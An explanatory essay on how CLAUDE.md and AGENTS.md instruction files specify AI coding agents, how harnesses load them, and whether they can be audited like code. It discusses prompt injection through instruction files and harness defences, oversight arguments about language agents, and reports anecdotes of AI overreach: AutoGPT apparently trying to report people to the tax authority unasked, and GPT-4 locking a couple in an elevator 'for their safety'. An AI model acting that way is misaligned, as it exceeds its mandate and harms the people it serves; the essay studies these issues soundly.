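# Instruction files and curated context as the specification of AI agents, and whether they can be audited like code

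## How written instructions came to do the work of workflow code

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot open a file, run a test or publish a package. To make it useful for such work, developers surround it with ordinary software that describes tools to the model (a command line, a file editor, a web search) and checks its output for requests to use them. When the software finds a request, it runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another request. A language model running in this loop is an agent, and the surrounding software is its harness.

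In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) analyzed the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has a harness of about 100 lines of Python: a loop, one prompt template, one tool that runs shell commands, a growing list of messages, and limits on cost and the number of steps. Its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix, fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, though the scores are self-reported and come from different models and dates. Larger harnesses use their extra code for safety, error recovery, cost control and extensions.

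A model retains nothing from one call to the next, so each time the harness has to send an assembled context containing everything relevant, including the system prompt (standing text that the agent's maker puts first), any instruction files, the conversation so far and the tool results. The context window limits the length of this context, and the model's recall worsens gradually as the context grows toward that limit. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a September 2025 post by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, attributes the decline partly to the architecture, in which every token (a word or piece of a word) can attend to every other, giving n² pairwise relations for n tokens, and partly to training, in which models see fewer long texts than short ones. Instructions therefore compete for space and attention with the material the agent gathers as it works.

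### Workflows and agents

Many early applications called a model from inside a program that fixed the order of work. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, published in December 2024, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang called this arrangement a workflow and distinguished it from an agent. A workflow runs models and tools along code paths that a programmer wrote in advance, while in an agent the model directs its own process and chooses which tools to use.

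The simplest workflow they describe is a chain. One model call writes the outline of a document, ordinary code checks whether the outline meets certain criteria, and another model call writes the document. They call the check a gate, and it is one in the strict sense, because it is code outside the model that can block the next step whatever the model outputs. In another pattern, routing, a first call classifies a customer's message as a refund request or a technical question, and the program sends it down the matching branch. The boundary between workflows and agents is not sharp. In one of their workflow patterns, a central model breaks a task into subtasks and hands them to other model calls, so much of the plan already comes from the model.

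Schluntz and Zhang were fairly cautious about agents. They recommended the simplest thing that works, which might be a single model call, and said workflows were predictable and consistent on well-defined tasks. Agents cost more and can compound their own errors. They recommended agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or hardcode a path, such as fixing a bug, where the files that need changing depend on the bug.

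### Why builders took the fixed steps out

The shift came partly from the need for flexibility and partly from how fast the models changed. In *Claude Code*, a May 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, Boris Cherny, lead engineer of Anthropic's coding agent of the same name, said his team built for what models would be able to do later and so put little scaffolding around them. He said the most natural way for an AI company to build a behaviour is to build it into the model, with the product around the model coming second. His example was a conversation that outgrows the context window. The team tried using code to rewrite old tool calls and cut old messages, then settled on asking Claude in English for a summary.

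Anthropic's *Claude Code*, a guide to the product from the same year, presents the absence of a prescribed workflow as a feature. By September, Anthropic had shortened its definition of agents to models autonomously using tools in a loop, and added that smarter models need less prescriptive engineering. The source code that Barbaste and colleagues examined fits this account. All eleven of their agents run on hand-written loops, and none imports a general-purpose agent framework, a library for assembling multi-step model applications.

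These are mostly builders' explanations of their own products, and Anthropic sells model access by the token, which agent loops tend to use in large numbers. Agentless, cited by Barbaste and colleagues, is a counterexample. It follows a fixed sequence of locating a bug, repairing it and validating the repair, and its makers reported results competitive with agent loops on an earlier bug-fixing benchmark. Removing the fixed steps was therefore a design choice that added flexibility but did not necessarily improve results on every task.

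When the program no longer fixes the order of steps, a builder influences a given run mainly through what the model receives. Anthropic calls this work context engineering and defines it as strategies for curating and maintaining the best set of tokens for the model at each call, including whatever lands in the context besides the prompt. Prompt engineering, the older practice, concerns how to write instructions well. Context engineering also covers tool descriptions, retrieved documents and message history, and someone or something has to redo the selection at every turn of the loop. The term predates Anthropic's post. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* traces it to the prompt engineer Riley Goodside in early 2023, and its revival in the summer of 2025 to Shopify's chief executive Tobi Lütke and the researcher Andrej Karpathy.

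Anthropic warns against carrying workflow code over into prose. Engineers who hardcode if-else logic in a system prompt to force exact behaviour get a prompt that is fragile and hard to maintain, while those who write only vague generalities give the model too little to go on. Anthropic recommends text between these extremes, specific enough to guide the model but with gaps left deliberately for its judgement.

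### One release procedure, written twice

Suppose a small software team has a rule for releases: run the tests, stop if they fail, update the version, ask before publishing. As workflow code it might look like this, with `npm test` as the command that runs the project's tests and `stop` ending the program:

```python
def release(version):
    tests = run("npm test")
    if tests.exit_code != 0:
        stop("Tests failed. Nothing released.")
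    notes = model("Summarise for users:", changes_since_last_release())
    update_version(version, notes)
    answer = ask_person(f"Publish {version}? Type yes: ")
    if answer != "yes":
        stop("Not published.")
    publish(version)
```

A model appears once here, to write the release notes. Now the same procedure as a paragraph in an instruction file, a text file kept with the project that the harness loads into the context:

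> To make a release, run the full test suite with `npm test`. If any tests fail, stop and report what failed. Otherwise update the version number and write a short summary of the changes for users. Always ask before publishing.

A new colleague would take the two for the same procedure. They distribute the decisions very differently.

| Decision | Workflow code | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a release? | A person calls `release` | The model infers it from the request |
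| Which tests run? | `npm test`, every time | The model issues the command, or some other one |
| Does a failure end the release? | Any exit code except 0 ends it | The model interprets the output |
| Which version number? | A person supplies it | The model picks one if the request names none |
| What do the notes say? | The model writes them | The model writes them |
| What counts as approval? | The typed word "yes" | The model interprets the conversation |
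| When does publishing happen? | On the last line, after both checks | Whenever the model issues the publish command |

If a test fails now and then for no good reason, the program stops. An agent may stop too, or it may rerun the test, see it pass and carry on, and the written instructions don't settle whether that is allowed. If someone wrote "get 2.4 out today" an hour earlier, the program still waits for its "yes", while the agent has to judge whether that message already answers the question it was going to ask. Written instructions also have advantages. If the tests fail because a package is missing from the machine, the program stops, but an agent can install the package, run the tests and finish the job, which is probably what the team wanted.

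The second version still uses some code. The test runner is a program with an exit code, and a team can require a check before the publish command runs. The paragraph can't block an action by itself. In its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic tells users to write a hook, which is code that the harness runs before a tool call, if they want to block an action regardless of what Claude decides.

The example is invented, but real procedures are written this way. Anthropic's 2025 guide includes an eight-step procedure for fixing a reported bug, written as numbered English sentences in a Markdown file (plain text with light formatting marks). The steps run from reading the report to running tests, passing style and type checks, and submitting the change for review. Guidance differs somewhat on where to put such a procedure. The AGENTS.md website suggests including deployment steps in the main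 instruction file, while Anthropic now advises moving multi-step procedures into a skill, a separate text that loads only when someone invokes it or the model finds it relevant. That adds a decision to the right-hand column of the table, because the model may now also decide whether to load the release paragraph.

### Where CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md came from

Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February 2025, alongside its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cherny told Latent Space that the team had many ideas for its memory architecture and shipped the simplest, a file called CLAUDE.md that the harness automatically reads into the context. The file has no required format, and the early guide suggests filling it with common commands, code style, testing instructions and the project's conventions for naming branches and merging changes.

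AGENTS.md grew out of the same need at a competitor. According to OpenAI (2025), the company released the format in August 2025 because its coding agent, Codex, needed a predictable place to find a project's conventions, build steps and testing requirements. The AGENTS.md site, however, attributes the format to work by OpenAI, Google, Cursor and others. An AGENTS.md file is standard Markdown that can use any headings and has no required fields. By December 2025, OpenAI counted more than 60,000 open-source projects using the format.

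That month OpenAI handed AGENTS.md to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation, so that no single company would control it. Anthropic and the payments company Block co-founded the body and contributed projects of their own. The foundation now maintains the format, and recent versions of Claude Code can also read AGENTS.md files, so a project can keep one file for several agents. A post on the foundation's blog says of AGENTS.md that a format can spread because it is convenient, or because everyone else has it, without anyone having shown that it changes what an agent does on a real task.

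### What still states the intended behaviour

The developer and blogger Simon Willison published *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), in which Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic remarked that a codebase is a specification, and perhaps the only copy a team has. Shihipar was talking about rewriting ordinary software, but the remark fits workflow code well. The ten lines above carried out the release procedure and were also its most exact statement. If a team deletes them, all that remains of the intended behaviour is the residual specification, meaning whatever else happens to express it.

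The specification for the release procedure includes the paragraph in the instruction file, the system prompt, the tool descriptions, and any gate that somebody has kept. It also includes any standing rule typed into the conversation, such as "never publish on a Friday", and the summary that may replace that conversation once the context window fills. These pieces have different authors. Some are in version control, where a team can see who changed what, while others last only for a session.

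Some of an agent's intended behaviour may not be written down anywhere. Cherny prefers to build behaviour into the model, and Willison reports that the Claude Code team recently cut its system prompt by 80% after finding that examples no longer help the newest models and that lists of prohibitions can make their work worse. Those models presumably do most of what the deleted text described without needing it, but a person reading the shorter prompt learns less about how Claude Code is supposed to behave.

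Instructions can also move back out of text. Barbaste and colleagues compared eight of their harnesses in April and July 2026 and saw behavioural policy moving from prompt prose into configuration. The part of an agent's specification that remains in prose can therefore differ considerably from one quarter to the next.

Anthropic's user article *Using CLAUDE.md files* calls CLAUDE.md a configuration file, but Anthropic's documentation says that Claude treats it as "context, not enforced configuration". The difference matters to anyone auditing an agent, which means establishing from artifacts and records what governs it, what it will do, and whether it did what it was meant to do. With the ten-line program, a reviewer can see that `publish` cannot run until the tests pass and a person types "yes". How much of that can the same reviewer establish from the paragraph of instructions, the rest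 of the assembled context and a record of what the agent did?

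## What agents' source code and documentation show

Most harnesses are open source, so a reviewer can start with the program that assembles the text. Barbaste and colleagues compared the loops, model connections, tools, context handling, safety controls, sub-agents and extensions of eleven agents, using releases from July 2026. They didn't run the agents, so the study describes the programs' structure but doesn't show how the agents behave. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's source, so they used a snapshot that circulated in March 2026, which they consider the study's weakest point for reproducibility. Reviewers can also misread source code. The study's April edition said Codex's permission rules were written in TOML, a configuration format, and the July edition corrects this to Starlark, a small programming language.

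Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) covers thirteen open-source agents in a similar way and doesn't rank them either. Rombaut thinks the model affects a benchmark score more than the harness does, and some bug descriptions in SWE-bench reveal the solution.

### Large programs, few decisions about the task

Most harnesses are large programs, although Cherny says his team puts little scaffolding around the model. Research tools such as mini-SWE-agent are exceptions. Barbaste and colleagues put the Claude Code snapshot at roughly half a million lines or more, the open-source agent OpenCode at about 578,000, and Hermes, from Nous Research, at about 642,000. Codex had about 1.12 million lines of Rust in July, up from 621,000 in April. Vibe, from the model maker Mistral, is much smaller at 63,000 lines, but it grew by 77% in the same three months.

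The size of a harness is a poor measure of how many task decisions its code makes. About three-fifths of OpenCode's non-test source is client software, including terminal, web and desktop interfaces. In Codex, plugins, a voice feature and the connections between its server and clients account for six-figure line counts.

The code closer to the model mostly handles what happens before and after the model's choices. Loop code can cap the length of a run. Google's Gemini CLI ends a session after 100 turns by default and Hermes allows 90 iterations, while Pi, an agent with a deliberately small core, has no limit. Tool code defines the available actions and how they run. Claude Code has 43 tools and can run several file reads at once, but it runs edits one at a time. Permission code can refuse an action or ask a person about it, and context code selects and orders the text for each call.

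None of this determines which files the agent opens, whether it writes a test first, or when it counts a bug as fixed. Barbaste and colleagues describe the developer's "program" in such a system as a natural-language task plus a tree of Markdown files.

Some agents keep parts of the workflow in code. After the model proposes an edit, the open-source agent Aider applies it, checks for style errors and test failures, and sends any problems back to the model, up to three times by default. Hermes makes the model continue if it has changed code and tries to finish without fresh evidence that the code works. In planning mode, Mistral Vibe lets the agent write only to a plan file, and asks the user to review the plan before the agent can change other files. Each of these mechanisms controls one point in a task, and the model chooses the other steps. It is therefore fair to call the procedure that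 code imposes on a task "thin", but not the program itself. The study did not measure what share of decisions code makes, which would require recorded runs.

Code can also affect results without fixing the order of steps. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which a system automatically revised an agent's harness. New tools raised the success rate by 3.3 percentage points, code running between steps by 2.2 and long-term memory by 5.6. The revised system prompt on its own lowered the rate by 2.3 points.

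Reading the source also shows whether the code implements what a prompt describes. In OpenCode, the model receives a description of the edit tool stating that the tool will return an error if the model hasn't read the file first. Barbaste and colleagues found no code that tracks reads, so a reviewer who saw only the prompt would have recorded a check that doesn't exist.

### How an instruction file reaches the model

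Harnesses differ at almost every step of loading an instruction file, starting with the filename they look for. Gemini CLI looks for GEMINI.md. Mistral Vibe looks for AGENTS.md in both the user's settings and the project. OpenCode searches up through the directories for AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or CONTEXT.md. Hermes first looks for its own file, searching up to the root of the repository, then for AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and finally .cursorrules, a format from the code editor Cursor. OpenHands, another open-source agent, reads both AGENTS.md and .cursorrules.

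Agents differ in how they handle multiple instruction files. Gemini CLI merges the user's global file, files from installed extensions and the project's own, depending on whether the user trusts the folder. OpenCode and Hermes stop at the first filename they find. If a team has written a rule only in CLAUDE.md, OpenCode no longer loads it once a colleague adds an AGENTS.md beside that file. Codex joins AGENTS.md files from the project root down to the directory where the session started. The file nearest that directory comes last, and Barbaste and colleagues point out that nothing else gives it precedence.

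Agents usually load nested instruction files later. OpenCode and, since version 2.19, Mistral Vibe add a subdirectory's AGENTS.md to the context when the agent's file-reading tool opens something beneath that subdirectory. Gemini CLI and Hermes deliver such files along with tool results. In Hermes, this leaves the start of the prompt unchanged so that the provider can reuse its cached work. OpenHands treats a nested AGENTS.md as a rule scoped to its directory. When files load this way, the instructions in force depend partly on what the agent has already chosen to look at, and an agent that never opens a file in a directory may never receive the rules for it.

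OpenCode can also load instructions from a web address. The repository then contains only the address, and whoever controls the page can change the agent's instructions without a commit.

Instruction files are also a route for prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text that a model may follow as instructions. Hermes scans every context file for known injection patterns and blocks the entire file if it finds one, so a false match would also remove the file's legitimate rules. OpenHands wraps text from the repository in markers that label it as untrusted, so protection depends on how the model responds to the label. Pi loads context files even from projects that the user hasn't marked as trusted and, according to its documentation, can't protect against injection through them.

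### Claude Code and AGENTS.md

According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads every CLAUDE.md from the directory where the session starts and from all directories above it, and joins them with the nearest one last. A CLAUDE.md in a subdirectory loads when Claude reads, writes or edits a file there, including when it views a single file with a shell command such as `cat`. A CLAUDE.md can import other files by path, and those can import more, up to four steps deep.

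Claude Code can read AGENTS.md directly only in version 2.1.277 or later. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) dates the change to 18 September 2026. By default, Claude Code ignores AGENTS.md if the starting directory or any directory above it contains a project CLAUDE.md or a CLAUDE.local.md, the file for private instructions that a developer keeps out of version control. Two colleagues can therefore run the same version of Claude Code on the same commit, and one of them loses the team's AGENTS.md because of a private file that the other can't see. A user can change a setting to load both kinds of file. Some sessions don't support AGENTS.md at all, sometimes including the first one after an upgrade from an older version.

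### One repository, three agents

Suppose the team from the release example keeps its release paragraph in a root AGENTS.md. A second AGENTS.md, in `packages/billing`, requires extra accounting tests before any release. An older CLAUDE.md at the root covers code style but not releases. A developer starts each agent at the root, with default settings and no other instruction files.

| File | Claude Code | OpenCode | Gemini CLI |
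|---|---|---|---|
| Root AGENTS.md: release procedure | Not loaded, because CLAUDE.md exists | Loaded at the start | Not loaded |
| `packages/billing/AGENTS.md`: accounting tests | Not loaded, for the same reason | Loaded once the agent reads a file in that directory | Not loaded |
| Root CLAUDE.md: code style | Loaded at the start | Not loaded, because AGENTS.md comes first | Not loaded |

When asked to release version 2.4, Claude Code has no instruction from the team to ask before publishing. OpenCode has that instruction, but it gets the one about accounting tests only if it reads a billing file, which it may not do during a release. Gemini CLI starts with none of the three instructions, though its model may find them while exploring the repository. Codex would load only the root AGENTS.md here, but it would have loaded both AGENTS.md files if the developer had started it in `packages/billing`.

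A team can fix part of this by adding the line `@AGENTS.md` to CLAUDE.md, which makes Claude Code import the root file. Under the documented defaults, Claude Code would still not load the billing file, because there is a CLAUDE.md in a directory above it.

Zarzycki checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories and found 2,388 with both CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md at the root. In 598 of these, about a quarter, the two files have separate content, as in the example. In 1,540, CLAUDE.md defers to AGENTS.md through a link, an import or a written pointer, and in 182, AGENTS.md defers to CLAUDE.md. A written pointer is weaker than an import because it works only if the model opens the other file.

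### What status the loaded text has

Claude Code inserts CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, according to Anthropic's glossary. Anthropic warns that if two instructions contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily", and that a project rule doesn't override a conflicting personal one even though it appears later. Users can run a command that has Claude search their instruction files for contradictions and for references to files that don't exist. This search can find a conflict before a run, but it can't guarantee which instruction Claude will follow if the conflict remains.

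An organization's administrators can install a CLAUDE.md file on every employee's machine. Individual developers can't exclude this file by name, but a session with CLAUDE.md loading turned off skips it. Anthropic describes the file as guidance and tells administrators to use managed settings for anything they need to enforce. The client program applies those settings regardless of what Claude decides.

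Mistral Vibe's system prompt gives the model an explicit ranking with seven levels: critical instructions, the user's requests, the repository's AGENTS.md, the user's own AGENTS.md, the prompt's defaults, skills and external tools, and finally outside data, which the model should treat only as data. A reviewer can use the ranking to work out which of two conflicting instructions should take priority. But the ranking is itself part of the prompt, so the model has to apply it, and a reviewer can't tell from the prompt alone whether it will.

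### The gap between the file and the assembled context

A reviewer who opens the instruction file in the repository may therefore be reading text that the model never received. Even a file that loads may be changed before it reaches the model. For example, Claude Code removes certain HTML comments from CLAUDE.md before inserting it, so maintainers can leave notes for one another.

The model also receives text that isn't in the repository. Codex has a separate system prompt for each generation of OpenAI's models, and a server supplies the current versions. Older prompt templates remain in Codex's source tree, but Barbaste and colleagues found that the code no longer refers to them, so a reader could easily study the wrong text. The prompt for GPT-5.2 forbids unrequested commits, while the prompt for GPT-5.6 doesn't contain the word "commit". If a team's AGENTS.md doesn't mention commits, switching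 between these models changes the written policy even if the repository stays the same.

OpenCode picks one of nine base prompts based on the model's name. Mistral runs experiments in which a server selects the prompt variant, so two users of the same release may get different prompts. Codex extracts memories from earlier sessions, uses an internal agent to consolidate them, and inserts them into new sessions. OpenHands instructs its model to save lasting facts in AGENTS.md, so the agent is one of the file's authors. That text is in the repository, but a reviewer needs the file's history to tell the team's rules from the agent's notes.

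To recover what governed a run, the most direct record is a copy of every request that the harness sent to the model, including the system prompt and tool descriptions. Each request repeats most of the previous one, so a practical log could store each piece of text once and record the order in which the pieces appeared. Requests alone don't explain why a rule was missing. For that, a log would also need:

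- the versions of the harness and the model, the settings in force, and any prompt variant that a server selected
- the path and exact content of every instruction file the harness loaded, including personal files and uncommitted changes
- the moment each file entered the context and what triggered it, such as the start of the session, an import or the reading of a nearby file
- the files that the harness found and skipped or blocked, with the reason
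- a copy of any text from a web address or a memory store, as it stood at the time
- every later removal or replacement of text, including compaction

Existing harnesses cover parts of this list. Mini-SWE-agent comes close to covering all of it for its simple case, because it fills in its prompt templates once, only ever adds messages and saves the whole sequence. OpenHands keeps a persistent log of events but builds the model's view from that log, so a reviewer would also need the code that builds the view. Pi's session file is append-only, and Barbaste and colleagues call it a complete audit trail. The file may not match what the model received, though, because extensions can rewrite the context and even the final request. Hermes preserves old sessions after compaction but has no append-only audit log.

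In Claude Code, the command `/context all` lists the instruction files in use, and an interactive session displays a line when it falls back to AGENTS.md. Claude Code Changelog's *v2.1.69* (2026), an unofficial changelog, lists an event that fires whenever a CLAUDE.md or rules file loads. A team could attach a script to that event to save a copy of each file. If an agent then published a release without asking, even though the repository's AGENTS.md required it to ask, the saved copies would show that the session had loaded only CLAUDE.md.

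## What makes code auditable, and what carries over to text

A reviewer can learn from a complete log of the assembled context which words the model received, but not what those words will make the agent do. A reviewer can work out most of what the ten-line release program will do by reading it. An auditor can ask the same seven questions about the program and the paragraph of instructions.

1. *Is this everything that governs the release?* A reviewer can start at `release` and follow each call to its definition, including the test command that `npm test` looks up in the project's settings. The list may be long, but it ends. For the paragraph, the reviewer needs the rest of the assembled context and also the habits the model acquired in training, which nobody can list.
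2. *Which version ran, and who changed it?* Version control answers this for the program, and for the paragraph too if the harness loaded the committed copy. It has no record of a rule that somebody typed into the conversation. A team that rents a model can note the model's name but can't inspect what changed between two versions of it.
3. *What does each statement mean?* The Python language fixes the meaning of `tests.exit_code != 0`. "The full test suite" could mean whatever `npm test` runs, or it could include slow browser tests that the command leaves out, and the model has to choose.
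4. *Do any statements conflict?* If a Python file defines `release` twice, the later definition replaces the earlier one, so the outcome is certain. If somebody has typed "never publish on a Friday" and a colleague asks for version 2.4 on a Friday, no rule of English settles which instruction wins.
5. *What does an edit change?* If a developer deletes the check for "yes", the program publishes whatever the person types, and every other line works as before. If the developer deletes "Always ask before publishing", the agent may stop asking, or it may keep asking because its training made it cautious.
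6. *Does the same input give the same behaviour?* Given the same test results and the same typed answer, the program takes the same path every time, and only the wording of the release notes varies. The agent may take a different path on each run.
7. *Can anyone detect a violation?* The program can't publish without a "yes", so a violation means that somebody went around it, perhaps by typing the publish command by hand. For the agent, a log of tool calls shows whether `npm test` passed before the publish command ran. Whether an earlier message amounted to approval is a matter of judgement, and two reviewers may disagree.

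Better logging would make text easier to audit for completeness, versions and violations. It would help much less with meaning, conflicts, edits and repeatability, which depend on how the model interprets the words.

### The case for readable text

Anyone on the team can read the release paragraph. A support manager who has never programmed can notice that it doesn't mention warning customers and add the missing sentence. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists clinicians, analysts and operations specialists among the people who can specify agents' work this way. Most of them would struggle to find the same omission in Python.

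Text files also work with the tools that teams already use for code. Version control keeps each revision with its author and date, a line-by-line comparison shows a deleted sentence, and a team can require a second person to approve any change. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), a study of prompts in open-source repositories, treats them as software artifacts that need maintenance. But of the 20 developers Liang, Lin and colleagues interviewed for *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024), seven used Git to track versions of their prompts, while others relied on spreadsheets, text documents or file names.

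Text can also state intent more directly than code. The program compares a typed answer with "yes", but nothing in it explains why a person has to approve a release. A reviewer has to find the reason in a comment or a requirements document, which may be out of date. Liang and colleagues point out that a prompt is both the requirements and the implementation, so the two can't diverge. But this also means that an auditor can't check one against the other, as they could with ordinary software, and can only compare the prompt with the agent's behaviour.

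The advantage over model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is much larger. If the release policy existed only in the weights, a reviewer would have to search billions of numbers with no way to tell which ones encoded it.

In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) rewrote the control logic of three agent systems as natural-language documents that set out stages, checks, retries and stopping conditions. A shared runtime carried out these instructions through model calls. For a bug-fixing system, the document was 2,900 tokens in three files, compared with 60,100 tokens of code in 68 files. For a system that operates desktop programs, it was 1,400 tokens, compared with 47,500 tokens of code. These figures somewhat overstate how much shorter the text is, because the code counts include machinery that the documents leave to the runtime and separate scripts.

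Pan and colleagues still keep tests, parsers and sandboxing in code, and they accept that their approach gives up the "hard determinism" of a coded harness. Their advice on wording is useful to auditors. "Be careful" is weak policy because it doesn't define any observable behaviour, whereas an instruction to write a state file before delegating work gives a reviewer something to look for.

### An older argument about oversight

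The hope that readable text would make agents easier to oversee is older than CLAUDE.md. Beren Millidge's *Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers* (2023), part of the background to that hope, describes a model wrapped in ordinary software as a new type of computer. The model is the processor, the context is the working memory, and the surrounding code is the program. Some of the properties Millidge noticed would make oversight harder, and he didn't claim that the design would help it. Inside a prompt, only convention separates instructions from data. An operation such as summarizing has many valid outputs, and the same input can produce different ones even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Millidge also assumed that the program was the code around the model, but in a current coding agent much of the program is in the context.

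In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made the full argument for oversight. They discussed systems such as Smallville, a simulated town in which a program stores each character's observations and plans as sentences and feeds the important ones to a model. Anyone can read such an agent's goals and plans, and can stop it if a plan looks dangerous. In two illustrative calculations, they lowered the estimated chance of a catastrophe caused by losing control of a general AI from about 10% to 0.05%, or to 1.9% on milder assumptions.

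Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conceded that the model itself remains uninterpretable, but answered that the programmed architecture gives each sentence its role, so that a stored goal functions as the agent's goal. No program assigns such roles to the sentences in an instruction file. The harness inserts the text, and the model's processing determines its effect. They also argued that the model would have no reason to mislead anyone, because it is not told that its outputs drive an agent. In current harnesses, the system prompt and tool descriptions include this information.

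They were also not very worried by evidence that a model's reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In the experiments they discussed, the prompt hinted at the answer the user wanted, and they expected agents' prompts to contain no such hints. They also failed to reproduce the effect with GPT-4. But ordinary work often contains such hints, for example "get 2.4 out today".

The forum post *Natural language alignment*, written when GPT-4 was at the frontier, considers giving an AI a body of alignment research and a short command to be aligned in the sense the research aims at. The post argues that the model fills in from its training what the command leaves out. This may produce good behaviour, but it makes auditing harder, because a reviewer can't learn from the command what the model has filled in. The release paragraph is also short because it relies on the model to fill in the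 rest. Seth Herd's *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* adds a caveat about the whole approach: later systems might do their core processing in something other than natural language.

An early reply to the optimists, *Scaffolded LLMs less obvious concerns*, accepts that readable internal text is good for safety but warns that a person and a model may understand the same plain sentence differently, even when the model isn't deceiving anyone. One example is Dan Neidle's anecdote about AutoGPT, an early AI agent. Somebody asked it to find agents advertising tax avoidance schemes, and it reportedly then tried to report them to the UK tax authority. A reviewer would not have expected that from reading the request.

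### When the interpreter is a model

In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, which Liang and colleagues date to 1979, Edsger Dijkstra argued that people were wrong to see formal notation as a burden, because the few simple rules a formal text must obey exclude a great deal of nonsense. He thought that what people call the naturalness of their own language is largely the ease of making "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

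The release example supports his point on a small scale. If a developer misspells `publish` in the program, Python stops with an error when it reaches that line, but no tool flags the change if someone adds "unless approval is implied" to the paragraph, even though that exception could cancel the rule.

Millions of people now use machines programmed in native languages without much difficulty, though Dijkstra also suspected that such machines would be as hard to make as to use. These machines don't always carry out an obvious mistake to the letter, which he said others had hoped for. An agent that reads `npm tset` in an instruction file will probably run `npm test`. That is convenient for the developer, but the text an auditor reads then differs slightly from the procedure that ran.

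A reviewer can't tell what an instruction will do from its text alone, because its interpretation varies with the model's weights and the rest of the context. Xu and colleagues compare a text workflow to a program that keeps every intermediate result in a global variable, which any later line can read. The text doesn't specify which earlier results a step should use. In their example, an agent chooses a patient's care programme. The procedure prescribes complex care if the patient has a high risk score or has recently needed acute care. The agent can go wrong by treating "or" as "and", or by following the doctor's request for chronic care and overlooking a recent episode of heart failure in the same context. Both errors are possible even though the procedure is correct and the agent has received all of it.

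Xu and colleagues also tested workflows rewritten so that each step declares what it reads and produces, and explicit conditions select the next step. Consistency rose by 56 percentage points across repeated runs and by 32 points across different models. Much of the inconsistency in text workflows is therefore avoidable, but avoiding it meant no longer writing the overall structure in plain text.

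Model updates can change behaviour without any edit to the team's files. One developer told Liang and colleagues that a minor version change "broke almost everything" and forced the team to rewrite many prompts. Developers also had trouble finding the cause of a failure. A programmer can pause a program at a chosen line and inspect it, but prompts have no equivalent, so several interviewees tried more or less random changes until something worked.

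These interviews date from 2024 or earlier. Liang and colleagues expected prompts to become less fragile as models improved, but they expected natural language to remain ambiguous. A reviewer who approves an instruction file has in effect approved it for one model, and should review it again when the model changes.

### How courts deal with ambiguous rules

Legal systems have always depended on rules in ordinary language that somebody else has to interpret. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues compare these rules with the written principles that developers use to train AI models. Those principles aren't instruction files, but they raise a similar problem. The paper describes a dialogue in which GPT-4 ran an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to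 harm. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a virus lockdown, the model locked them in the elevator for their own safety.

Legal systems limit ambiguity without eliminating it. A hierarchy of laws settles some conflicts. In the United States, for example, federal law overrides state law. Precedent obliges judges to follow earlier decisions. Canons of construction, the conventions for reading statutes, narrow the acceptable interpretations. Courts can strike down a law that is too vague to guide anyone, and agencies can turn a broad statute into detailed regulations.

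Instruction files have rough counterparts to some of these. Mistral Vibe's seven-level ranking is a hierarchy, although only the model applies it. A commit message that explains why the team added a rule resembles the legislative record that judges consult, although the harnesses described earlier don't load such messages by default. Precedent is mostly missing. If an agent decides on Monday that "get 2.4 out today" counts as approval, Tuesday's session has no record of the decision unless someone has written it down. There is also no appeal unless a person reviews the log.

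He and colleagues measured how much interpretations differ. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published principles and asked five open models to judge whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each. For each case they computed the entropy of the verdicts:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

P(y) is the share of judges who gave verdict y. The entropy is zero when all five judges agree. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 0.72 for a four-to-one split and about 0.97 for a three-to-two split. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the cases. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one judge dissented in more than 85% of cases.

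Those numbers probably overstate the problem for a release procedure. A single dissenting judge counts as disagreement, many of the rules are far vaguer than "run `npm test`", and newer models might agree more often. The experiment also tested judgements about compliance, not whether an agent would comply. It applies more directly to auditors who use a model to check logs against an instruction file, because their findings may depend on the model they choose.

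Telling all five judges to read a rule in the same way generally reduced disagreement. He and colleagues tried 12 reading strategies on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, including a narrow one that keeps close to the words and a broad one that looks to the purpose. Many strategies helped with some rules, but only a few helped with others. On a narrow reading of "always ask before publishing", the agent must ask even after being told "get 2.4 out today". On a broad reading, the rule is meant to secure consent, which that message already gives. Adding a line that tells the agent to read release rules literally would probably help, although the model has to interpret that line too. All five judges could also agree on a reading that the rule's author would reject.

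The other remedy He and colleagues tested is to rewrite a rule until different readers agree on it. For the release, the rule might become "stop if `npm test` exits with any code other than 0, even if a second run passes". Two reviewers would rarely disagree about that sentence, but an agent that obeyed it would stop over a missing package, just as the program does. Lawyers know this trade-off between precise rules and broad standards. A team that keeps making its instructions more precise comes close to writing the program.

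### The limits of auditing workflow code

Auditors don't get perfect answers from code either. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will finish, and later work extended the result to almost any interesting question about what programs do. Tools that analyse code without running it must therefore sometimes miss a fault, raise a false alarm or give up. Size also limits human review, because a reviewer can read ten lines in a minute but nobody reads the 1.12 million lines of Codex that way.

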